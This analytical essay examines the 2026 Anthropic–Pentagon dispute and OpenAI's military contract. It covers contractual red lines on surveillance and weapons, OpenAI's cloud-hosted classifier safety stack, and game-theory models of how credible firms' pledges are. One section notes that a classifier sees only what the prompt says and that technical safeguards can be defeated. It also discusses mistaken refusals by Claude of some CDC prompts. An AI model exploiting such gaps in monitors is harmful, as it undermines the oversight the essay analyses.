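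The remaining option is termination. When asked what would happen if the government broke the contract, OpenAI said it could end the agreement, "as with any contract". Tillipman objects that termination withdraws the whole system after the forbidden use has happened, so it is a poor way to deal with one bad search. She also objects that the government might not let a supplier leave. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A post by President Trump on 27 February also suggests this, since Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

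By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers, so it has less reason to stop any of them from leaving and less to fear if one does. A supplier that the Pentagon cannot replace may be unable to leave, while one that is easy to replace has little leverage. If a replacement exists but would take months to install, the threat of disruption could restrain the Pentagon a little, though hardly over a single search.

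### OpenAI's case for its safety stack

OpenAI puts a lot of weight on technical controls because they can act before a search runs. Tillipman, who is skeptical of the contract language, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper.

OpenAI says it provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, where it runs the safety stack. The stack includes classifiers, programs trained to recognize certain kinds of request, which OpenAI can update. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over all this and will not supply models without safety training. It contrasted this with other labs, which it said had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

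If this is accurate, OpenAI has much of the residual control that Birch lacked. A classifier could flag or block the Tulsa search, and OpenAI would decide whether to let similar searches through. OpenAI could also observe breaches that Anthropic could not. Customers and legislators would gain less, because cleared staff generally can't tell the public what they see on classified systems.

A classifier is also limited to the information it receives. A table of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Tulsa, and the analyst may not say in the prompt which legal authority they are using. The cleared staff could ask, but OpenAI hasn't said how many requests they review. Determined people can also sometimes defeat technical safeguards of any kind.

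*A Tale of Three Contracts* disputes the contrast with Anthropic, arguing that Anthropic already had the kind of safeguards OpenAI advertised as new. According to the post, Claude Gov had a custom safety stack, with trained refusals and classifiers that could reject a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic had engineers on site who could monitor queries.

The California court's findings in August contradict much of that. Claude Gov had received safety training, so it may well have refused some requests, but its monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. OpenAI's remark about reliance on usage policies therefore seems a fair description of Anthropic's limits on military use, which the court found were purely contractual.

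Each firm had a motive for its account. It helped OpenAI to describe strong controls because it was answering critics who thought it had given in, while Anthropic benefited from describing weak ones because it was accused of being a firm that might sabotage the military. Anthropic gave its account in court, where the government did not rebut it despite having every reason to, and nobody has tested OpenAI's account in the same way.

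The emphasis on the cloud is less convincing. A model in a data center can still select targets or steer a drone, and *A Tale of Three Contracts* reports that Anthropic considered the cloud-only term irrelevant. Cloud hosting does not put the supplier in charge either. Third-party cloud providers helped deploy Claude, and Anthropic still could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was in use. Control depends on whose staff can change the software on the servers. OpenAI says its own staff can, which is a much stronger point in its favor than the location of the servers.

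### When the safety stack blocks a lawful request

Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers decide the Tulsa search is lawful, but OpenAI's classifier blocks it anyway. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI has "full discretion" over the classifier. Tillipman asks which provision controls, and the answer isn't in any published text.

If OpenAI's discretion takes precedence over the permission for lawful uses, the company has a more effective veto over those uses than Anthropic ever had. If the permission takes precedence, blocking a lawful use is a fault that OpenAI has to fix. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, OpenAI seems to believe that the Pentagon will respect the stack's refusals, while others deeply doubt it.

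Pentagon policy favors the permission. In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models free from policy constraints on lawful military applications, and Tillipman reasonably reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. Altman didn't sound as if he had a veto when he told OpenAI staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions". He also hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the Pentagon will tolerate the stack as long as OpenAI's models are good enough. Altman expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

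The March amendment may matter more here than its loopholes suggest. *A Tale of Three Contracts* describes a belief, without endorsing it, that under an all-lawful-use clause a supplier may not design its safety stack to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests unless the contract forbids the use. If that is correct, OpenAI had no right to block the analysis of bought data in February but has had one since March. It could build a classifier around its own reading of "tracking" and "monitoring", and the Pentagon would have to start any dispute over the result. That would be a real advantage for OpenAI, even if it might eventually lose the dispute.

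A draft clause for civilian agencies shows how a contract can settle the conflict openly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, published it on 6 March 2026. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the clause gave the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. Tillipman quotes another provision that barred systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A supplier would have been in breach if its classifier enforced a red line against a lawful request.

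The draft would also have affected companies that had no contract with the government. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to certify that the AI developer behind its tool complied with every provision, even though it uses that developer's model on standard terms it cannot negotiate.

GSA published a revised clause on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The new version pulled back from the sweeping license and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It was still a proposal on 3 August, when an association of government suppliers submitted its *Comments on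 Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

Google's reported terms also favor the government. The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google must also help modify its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If Google's filter blocked the Tulsa search, Google would apparently have to help change the filter at the Pentagon's request.

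The no-veto clause covers only "lawful" decisions, so in principle Google could still object to an unlawful one, but the Pentagon would again be the first to judge whether a decision was lawful. Altman had conceded much the same about operational decisions. The firms differ more clearly over the filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasts Google's duty to adjust them with OpenAI's "full discretion", and notes that both companies profess the same red lines. It also quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who criticized the company for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". But the comparison relies on a report in The Information for Google's filter terms and on OpenAI's own claim about its discretion.

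### Why the Pentagon objects to supplier control

The Pentagon has a serious reason for wanting the final say. Safeguards sometimes refuse requests by mistake, and a unit under fire can't wait for a fix, so a mistaken refusal could get people killed. A similar problem arose in a less urgent civilian setting in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the California court, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem, and nothing suggested malice or even negligence.

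The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might deliberately disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", as Michael wrote in the memo that justified the supply chain risk designation. He noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports connected the episode with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

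In the California case, Michael raised the danger of a sudden shutdown in a declaration to the court. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in new versions. Deployed Claude models are static, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to change one. The court concluded that the reasons for the designation appeared to be a pretext.

The appeals court in Washington, applying a different and broader statute, took seriously the risk posed by new versions of Claude. Anthropic had said that it had no "kill switch". The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not need to find bad motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon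 "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the department considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

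The two courts' descriptions of the technology are compatible, because Anthropic had no control over a model already in use but considerable control over the next one. That control was still limited, since the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. They could have rejected a version that refused too many requests, but would then have had to keep using an aging model.

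By the same reasoning, OpenAI's arrangement should worry the Pentagon more. A company that runs live classifiers and can update them can more easily interrupt an operation than one that hands over a finished model. Yet Tillipman writes that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a supplier disabling the system mid-operation. That makes sense only if OpenAI cannot block requests that the Pentagon considers lawful, in which case the safety stack is weaker than OpenAI says, or if OpenAI can block them but the Pentagon trusts it not to. Either way, OpenAI's claim that its red lines are "more enforceable" than Anthropic's has less support than the description of the architecture suggests.

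Some defenders of the Pentagon object to supplier control in principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, add that even without ill will, a supplier's routine updates, refusals and power to withdraw can change what a military is able to do. They propose that the state own the software layer that sets refusal rules, chooses among models, keeps the logs and approves actions, with commercial models as replaceable parts underneath. Their proposal is conceptual and untested. It would address the military's concern about interruptions, but it would also remove the supplier's technical means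 of enforcing a red line, so the supplier would have to rely on the contract alone.

In August 2025, before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon published a guide for officials on acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) examines the guide, which aims in part to let the Pentagon modify and upgrade these systems with or without the original contractor. If the Pentagon holds such rights over the system OpenAI supplies, it might be able to change the filters without OpenAI's help. The clauses OpenAI has published do not mention these rights.

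## Why matching statements tell outsiders little

The government has withheld much of the contract text, and the filters run on classified networks, so outsiders depend heavily on what the firms say about themselves. Economists would class most of those statements as cheap talk, because a firm loses nothing by making them, they bind nobody, and outsiders can't check them. Cheap talk can be very informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing, but an AI firm and the people judging it only partly want the same thing.

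### When cheap talk is believable

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, though her employer doesn't. If an able Sally would be bored in an easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in a demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays more and the employer can't easily monitor her work, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she will say her ability is high and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

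Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. They call a message about the speaker's own plans self-committing if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry out those plans.

"We will not allow mass surveillance" is not self-signaling, because a firm gains customers and recruits when people believe it, whether or not it is true. It may be partly self-committing. If researchers join because of a red line and would quit if the firm crossed it, the firm has a reason not to cross it. That reason holds only if the researchers would find out about a violation, and most of them would not if it happened on a classified network.

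Statements of solidarity between rivals have a similar weakness. On 26 February Altman told OpenAI's staff that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". Axios noted that the Pentagon would find it much harder to replace Claude if other leading firms took Anthropic's position. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game with this structure, in which two hunters each choose to hunt stag or rabbits. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

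Suppose two hunters can each hunt stag or rabbits, and one of them, Artemis, says she will hunt stag. If the other hunter believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best to keep her word. But she would want the other to hunt stag even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8, rather than the 7 she gets if both hunt rabbits. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such a promise isn't credible, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help in practice.

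An AI firm that declares solidarity with a rival is in much the same position as Artemis. It wants the rival to hold out whether it plans to hold out too or to sign, because the rival's refusal would leave more of the business to a firm that signs. Altman's declaration was therefore compatible with either plan, although he told staff in the same memo that OpenAI would look for a deal.

It would still be a mistake to ignore the firms' statements altogether. Game theorists point out that listeners can always treat cheap talk as babble, which leaves speakers no reason to do anything but babble. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when people share a language and some interests. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.

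### Why firms of different strictness use the same words

A firm may want outsiders to think it is stricter than it is, but only somewhat stricter. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a speaker with this kind of bias can convey. Their model can be applied to red lines.

Let t be a firm's true strictness, from 0 (it would drop its red lines at the first request) to 1 (it would never drop them). Only the firm knows t, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. After hearing the firm's statement, outsiders choose a level of trust between 0 and 1. They want it to match t, because too much trust exposes them to misuse and too little loses them a good supplier. The firm wants trust of t + b, where b is a positive number that everyone knows. If b is 0.1, a firm with t = 0.35 wants trust of 0.45. It wouldn't want 0.9, perhaps because its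 staff would then expect it to refuse contracts it means to sign.

Outsiders can't rely on precise statements here. If they believed whatever number a firm announced, every firm would add 0.1 to its true number. If outsiders subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, firms would add 0.2.

A cruder scale can work. Suppose firms make only two statements, "we are strict" and "we are flexible", and that firms above some cutoff c make the first. Outsiders can't distinguish the firms within a group, so they give each group its average: c/2 for the flexible firms and (1 + c)/2 for the strict ones. A firm exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two statements. It wants trust of c + b, so c + b has to lie halfway between the two levels on offer:

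c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2

Solving for c gives a cutoff of 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the two levels of trust are 0.15 and 0.65. A firm at 0.25 would like to exaggerate slightly and be trusted at 0.35, but 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is, so it admits to being flexible. A firm at 0.35 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it claims to be strict, as does a firm at 0.95. Outsiders therefore hear the same claim from a firm that would give way under moderate pressure and from one that almost never would.

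The firm at 0.95 wants to set itself apart. But if outsiders began to give a trust level of 0.95 to any firm that used some new phrase, a firm at 0.85 would use the phrase too, because it wants that level of trust.

If b is smaller, firms can sustain more than two statements. The maximum, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Each group of firms is 4b wider than the group below it.

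| Bias b | Most statements possible | Firms that make the strictest statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 |

At b = 1/4 the two-statement cutoff falls to zero, so every firm claims to be strict and the claim carries no information. Even when b is tiny, the strictest statement covers the widest range of firms. (The general theorem behind these results is correct, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof and replaced it.)

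Outsiders learn something from the two-statement scale, but they can't use it to rank two firms that both claim to be strict. With b = 0.1, that claim rules out the laxest 30% of firms, and the outsiders' typical error (root mean square) falls from about 0.29 to 0.18.

The same statement can also mean different things if one firm gains more from being trusted. When there are only two possible statements, a claim to be strict implies a strictness above 0.4 for a firm with b = 0.05, but only above 0.1 for a firm with b = 0.2. Nobody has measured b for Anthropic or OpenAI, and it may not be a fixed number. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture notes point out that if a firm wants as much trust as possible however strict it is, its statements convey nothing.

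In this model, each firm picks the statement that serves it best and outsiders interpret it correctly, yet the statements are still vague. So a phrase like "mass surveillance" may stay undefined because a more precise one would either hurt the firm or attract imitators. Haste can also produce vague wording. Altman admitted that OpenAI's first agreement was hasty, which could explain some of its loose phrases, such as "unconstrained monitoring". Outsiders can't tell from the text alone whether an omission was strategic or rushed.

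### Addressing staff and the Pentagon at once

In February, many employees at both firms wanted to hear that their company would refuse certain lawful uses, while the Pentagon wanted to hear that it wouldn't. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker in this position. In one example, a company wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not. Neither would believe the company in private. If it has to tell both the same thing in public, a lie that would help it with one audience would hurt it with the other, so it may do best to be honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

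A second audience can also make communication less frank, which "Cheap Talk with Two Audiences" calls subversion. Heads of state who might be frank with each other in private may only posture if the public is listening.

The table applies their model to an AI firm, with invented payoffs. Keeping its staff is worth 5 to a strict firm and 3 to a flexible one. A Pentagon contract is worth 2 to a strict firm, which would refuse part of the work, and 4 to a flexible one.

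| What both audiences conclude | Result | Strict firm gets | Flexible firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is strict | Staff stay, no contract | 5 | 3 |
| The firm is flexible | Staff leave, contract | 2 | 4 |
| They can't tell | Staff stay, contract | 7 | 7 |

Either firm would claim to be strict if it spoke only to its staff, and flexible if it spoke only to the Pentagon. If each must make one public statement that both audiences believe, the strict firm does better by telling the truth (5 against 2), and so does the flexible firm (4 against 3). Public statements could therefore be honest and informative.

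But both firms could do better still if nobody could tell whether a firm is strict or flexible, as long as employees quit only when fairly sure that their firm is flexible, and the Pentagon walks away only when fairly sure that the firm is strict. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If each would stay for an even chance at it, the boss keeps both by "remaining inscrutable". A strict firm has this motive as much as a flexible one, so ambiguity isn't evidence of bad faith.

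Altman's memo of 26 February suited both employees and the Pentagon. Employees of OpenAI and Google had signed a letter that day urging their executives to resist the Pentagon's pressure. The memo made an exception for uses "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance. An employee could read this as a ban on surveillance, while a Pentagon official could read it as a promise of all lawful uses, with a technical caveat about the cloud. Altman may have thought the two readings were equivalent, and he wrote that he wanted to avoid "the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous".

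The memo was addressed to staff, but Axios had obtained it by that evening. Executives at these companies must expect officials to read what they write to employees. A few days later, someone leaked an internal Anthropic post written within hours of the supply chain risk announcement. Anthropic apologized for the post, which suggests that the company would not have sent it to the Pentagon.

By 3 March OpenAI had its agreement, and Altman took a firmer tone with staff. According to a partial CNBC transcript quoted by the technology blog Techdirt, he told them they might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." This doesn't contradict the red lines, though it sounds like a retreat from the memo. Anthropic took the same position on military operations in its apology, writing that no private company should be involved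 in operational decisions and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

Anthropic's public wording was less ambiguous. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supported all lawful national security uses "aside from the two narrow exceptions". Employees and officials could see that Anthropic wanted to exclude some lawful uses. But by then the Pentagon already knew this from months of talks, and Anthropic had little to gain from ambiguity.

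### When a false statement has a price

All of this assumes that lying has no consequences for the speaker. Some economists have studied the opposite extreme, in which speakers may withhold facts but cannot lie about them. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009), Navin Kartik studies the cases in between, where a speaker can lie but faces consequences, which might be a fine, a lawsuit or a bad conscience. Kartik finds that speakers still exaggerate, but that listeners can allow for this and tell many of them apart. At the top of the scale, however, some speakers always end up making the same claim, no matter how severe the consequences of lying, because a stricter speaker can't say anything stronger than the strongest possible claim.

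Small penalties for misreporting change little. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) shows that as the penalty shrinks, the outcome comes arbitrarily close to that of pure cheap talk. Even a large fine deters little if regulators can rarely prove the lie, just as a $5 million penalty didn't deter the police from a search that Birch would struggle to prove.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove intent. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had broken the resulting order. A ChatGPT subscriber who chose OpenAI for its red lines could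 likewise count as a misled customer.

An FTC case over military use would still be unlikely. The agency often obtains only an order to stop for a first deception, with fines if the company disobeys. The evidence would be on classified systems. The president appoints the agency's leaders, so the administration that asked a supplier for concessions to the Pentagon would have to bring the case against the supplier for making them.

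California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and may not make false statements about complying with it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the ceiling on each firm's 2025 Pentagon contract.

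The red lines mostly fall outside SB 53. Surveillance doesn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it wouldn't cover the Pentagon's lawful use of an autonomous weapon. A large developer could voluntarily bring its red lines under the law by writing them into its safety framework. Falsely claiming to follow them would then be illegal.

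### Anthropic's share prospectus

Securities law has stronger penalties. If the registration statement for new shares contains a material falsehood, buyers can sue the company for their losses without showing that it meant to deceive them. The rule that protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic took on this liability when it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and OpenAI would too if it published one.

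According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, however the litigation ends. It added that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra contractual protections. These warnings make it more believable that the dispute hurts Anthropic's business, though companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of. The warnings don't commit Anthropic to keeping its two restrictions, and they would not become false if it gave up both next year.

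In the prospectus, Anthropic also estimates that customers who broke its product rules accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). It warned that tighter restrictions on these customers could slow its growth. Firms rarely volunteer such figures, and an outsider can learn more from this one than from another statement that the company takes misuse seriously. But the estimate covers violations of all kinds, so it doesn't show how Anthropic would treat a military customer.

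Investors are another audience, and they may not want to hear that a company will give up revenue on principle. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about AI safety, read the prospectus closely and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a company that wants to claim a big mission but also "sound as much as possible like a normal company". This is one commentator's reading, but the incentive is real. In February Anthropic had reason to stress how much it would sacrifice, and in October it had reason to reassure potential shareholders.

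### Puffery and vague pledges

Even where a law applies, a company can defend a vague statement as puffery, meaning a claim so general or promotional that no reasonable person would rely on it. Hewlett-Packard used this defense after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of the company's ethics code. Shareholders argued that HP had misled them by promoting the code. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their argument, reasoning that such codes are "inherently aspirational" and don't amount to a statement that everyone obeys them.

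Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of authoritarian governments building surveillance states with AI, and said it was committed to working with free societies to counteract this. It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove this commitment false.

"No mass domestic surveillance" is more specific, and a court might not dismiss it as puffery. But the wording is still vague enough to protect a company, because a plaintiff would have to show that a particular use was mass surveillance. OpenAI could answer that it had always meant illegal surveillance, and its published contract text would support that reading, at least for February.

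OpenAI's claims about its safety stack are easier to prove wrong than its statements of principle. It says, for example, that the Pentagon's models run only in the cloud and that cleared OpenAI staff work alongside the military. Inventing facts like these is legally riskier than overstating principles, so outsiders have more reason to believe these claims. But the same risk gives a cautious company a reason to replace specific statements with general ones, so laws against deception can make public pledges vaguer.

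Companies can also reserve the right to change their rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, includes a notice that the company will update it "as our technology and the associated risks evolve". If Anthropic openly removed a restriction, a customer who had relied on it would struggle to show that the old version had been a lie.

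## What refusing a contract reveals

Anthropic could state its red lines at no cost, but its refusal on 26 February put revenue at risk. A refusal is a costly signal if a less committed firm would have found it too expensive. To judge whether this one was, an outsider has to estimate what Anthropic expected to lose and gain by refusing, then ask whether a firm that cared little about surveillance or autonomous weapons would have signed.

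### Signals that other firms would not copy

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, employers can't see which applicants are able, so they pay a wage of 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else. A unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. If employers require 1.5 units, the less able worker doesn't enroll, because he would spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1. The able worker enrolls because he spends only 0.75. Education then separates the two even if it teaches nothing useful. If employers require 0.8 units, both workers enroll, and if they require 2.5, neither enrolls, so in both cases employers can't use education to tell them apart.

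*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), by the political scientist James Fearon, examines how governments make threats believable. A government can sink costs by spending money it can't recover, for example to move troops to a border. It can also tie its hands by doing something that will hurt it only if it later backs down, such as promising voters that it will defend an ally. In Fearon's model, leaders generally do better by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because backing down would then hurt them.

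Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from a Georgetown University research center. They added installment costs, which continue into the future, and reducible costs, which the sender can later recover. In one of their examples, Anthropic held back an early version of Claude until a competitor released something similar. They argued that giving up the revenue made the company's statements about safety more credible. OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the rush that followed ChatGPT's launch had drawn attention away from it. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her about the report.

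Anthropic's refusal in 2026 involved most of these costs. The canceled contract was a sunk cost, and exclusion from defense work is an installment cost that lasts as long as the designation does. New customers could offset part of both. Amodei also tied the company's hands by announcing that it could not "in good conscience" accept the terms, since accepting them a week later would have been embarrassing. But money already lost gives a company no reason to refuse the next demand, so the canceled contract is evidence of Anthropic's preferences in February and only indirect evidence of what it will do later.

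### When a refusal separates two firms

Let v be how much a firm dislikes the use that the customer wants to make of its product, and r the reputation it gains by refusing. Let k be the price of refusing, meaning the value of the contract plus the punishment the firm expects. The firm refuses if

v + r > k

Suppose v is 12 for a committed firm and 1 for an uncommitted one. The table shows what each firm does at different values of r and k.

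| Reputational gain r | Price k | Committed firm (v = 12) | Uncommitted firm (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 15, refuses | 4, signs |
| 10 | 10 | 22, refuses | 11, refuses |
| 3 | 16 | 15, signs | 4, signs |
| 10 | 16 | 22, refuses | 11, signs |

If the contract pays 10 and the reputational gain from refusing is 3, only the committed firm refuses, so outsiders can tell which firm it is. If the gain is 10, the uncommitted firm also refuses, for the publicity, and outsiders learn nothing from the refusals. A higher price in that case would lead the uncommitted firm to sign while the committed firm still refused. But if the price is high and the gain is small, even the committed firm signs.

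The reputational gain from refusing also depends on what outsiders believe. Suppose a refusal earns 10 if they are certain the firm is committed and 5 if they think the odds are even. If only committed firms refused, a refusal would earn 10, and uncommitted firms would start refusing too. If every firm refused, a refusal would earn only 5, and uncommitted firms would sign again. With equal numbers of both kinds, the balance is reached when one uncommitted firm in nine refuses. Outsiders are then 90% confident that a firm that refuses is committed, the reward is 9, and an uncommitted firm does equally well by signing or refusing. This assumes that outsiders consider how little the firm gave up by refusing, which customers who switch apps in a burst of enthusiasm may not do.

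Real firms misjudge their interests, so it is better to work with probabilities. Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a firm is committed to its red lines, and thinks a committed firm would refuse 80% of the time and an uncommitted one 10%. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the outsider's confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If an uncommitted firm would refuse 40% of the time, confidence rises only to 67%. A skeptic who starts at 20% ends at 67% in the first case and 33% in the second. So two people can see the same refusal, reason correctly and still disagree, either because they began with different views of Anthropic or because they differ on how attractive refusing would be to an uncommitted firm.

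### What Anthropic could foresee

Only the losses and gains that Anthropic expected on 26 February bear on its motives. The contract was small, worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Particle News' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 as It Eyes a Possible IPO* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) at roughly $14 billion in February, so the contract would have supplied at most about 0.7% of it.

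The threatened punishment was much larger, and Anthropic had clear warning of it. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said he would stop the company from partnering with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. That account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed. Anthropic later estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

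Anthropic still had to guess whether Hegseth would carry out the threat. It might have doubted that he would, since Reuters calls the eventual designation unprecedented and Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting. To use invented figures, if Anthropic saw a 25% chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss would be $750 million, more than seven times a year's revenue from the contract. On almost any plausible figures, the threat made up most of the expected financial loss from refusing. What outsiders can infer from the refusal therefore depends on how seriously Anthropic took the threat, which nobody outside the company knows.

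Anthropic had less reason to expect President Trump's legal threats or the personal attacks on its leaders. It also could not have known that its rival OpenAI would sign within hours and give its own angry customers a reason to leave.

### Losses after the refusal

Federal agencies began dropping Claude on 27 February. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, and the agency that manages nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Government contractors reacted too, including some outside defense. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

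Judge Rita Lin of the California court partly reversed this purge on 26 March with a preliminary injunction. The injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before the president's post, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and the court cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. An agency that needs a product can evidently work with a company that the Pentagon has labeled a risk.

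The injunction did not cover a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Hegseth wrote that the department had thrown Anthropic out "forever".

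Nobody has published a reliable total for the losses. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters. The company more cautiously told the California court that it feared losing 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the measures took full effect. It made that estimate while asking the court for relief, and the injunction then blocked many of the measures.

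Roytburg also links the dispute to an export-control order in June, which led Anthropic to take two new models offline. Better evidence is needed before counting this as a consequence of refusing the contract. Media reports trace the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, who found a way to extract information about software vulnerabilities and took it to the White House. Hostility left over from February may have influenced the response, but the reports don't establish that.

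### Customers and revenue

Consumers rewarded Anthropic quickly. Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store the weekend after the refusal. The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, on 28 February. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their subscriptions, though it had started earlier that month over other complaints, including a donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting Trump.

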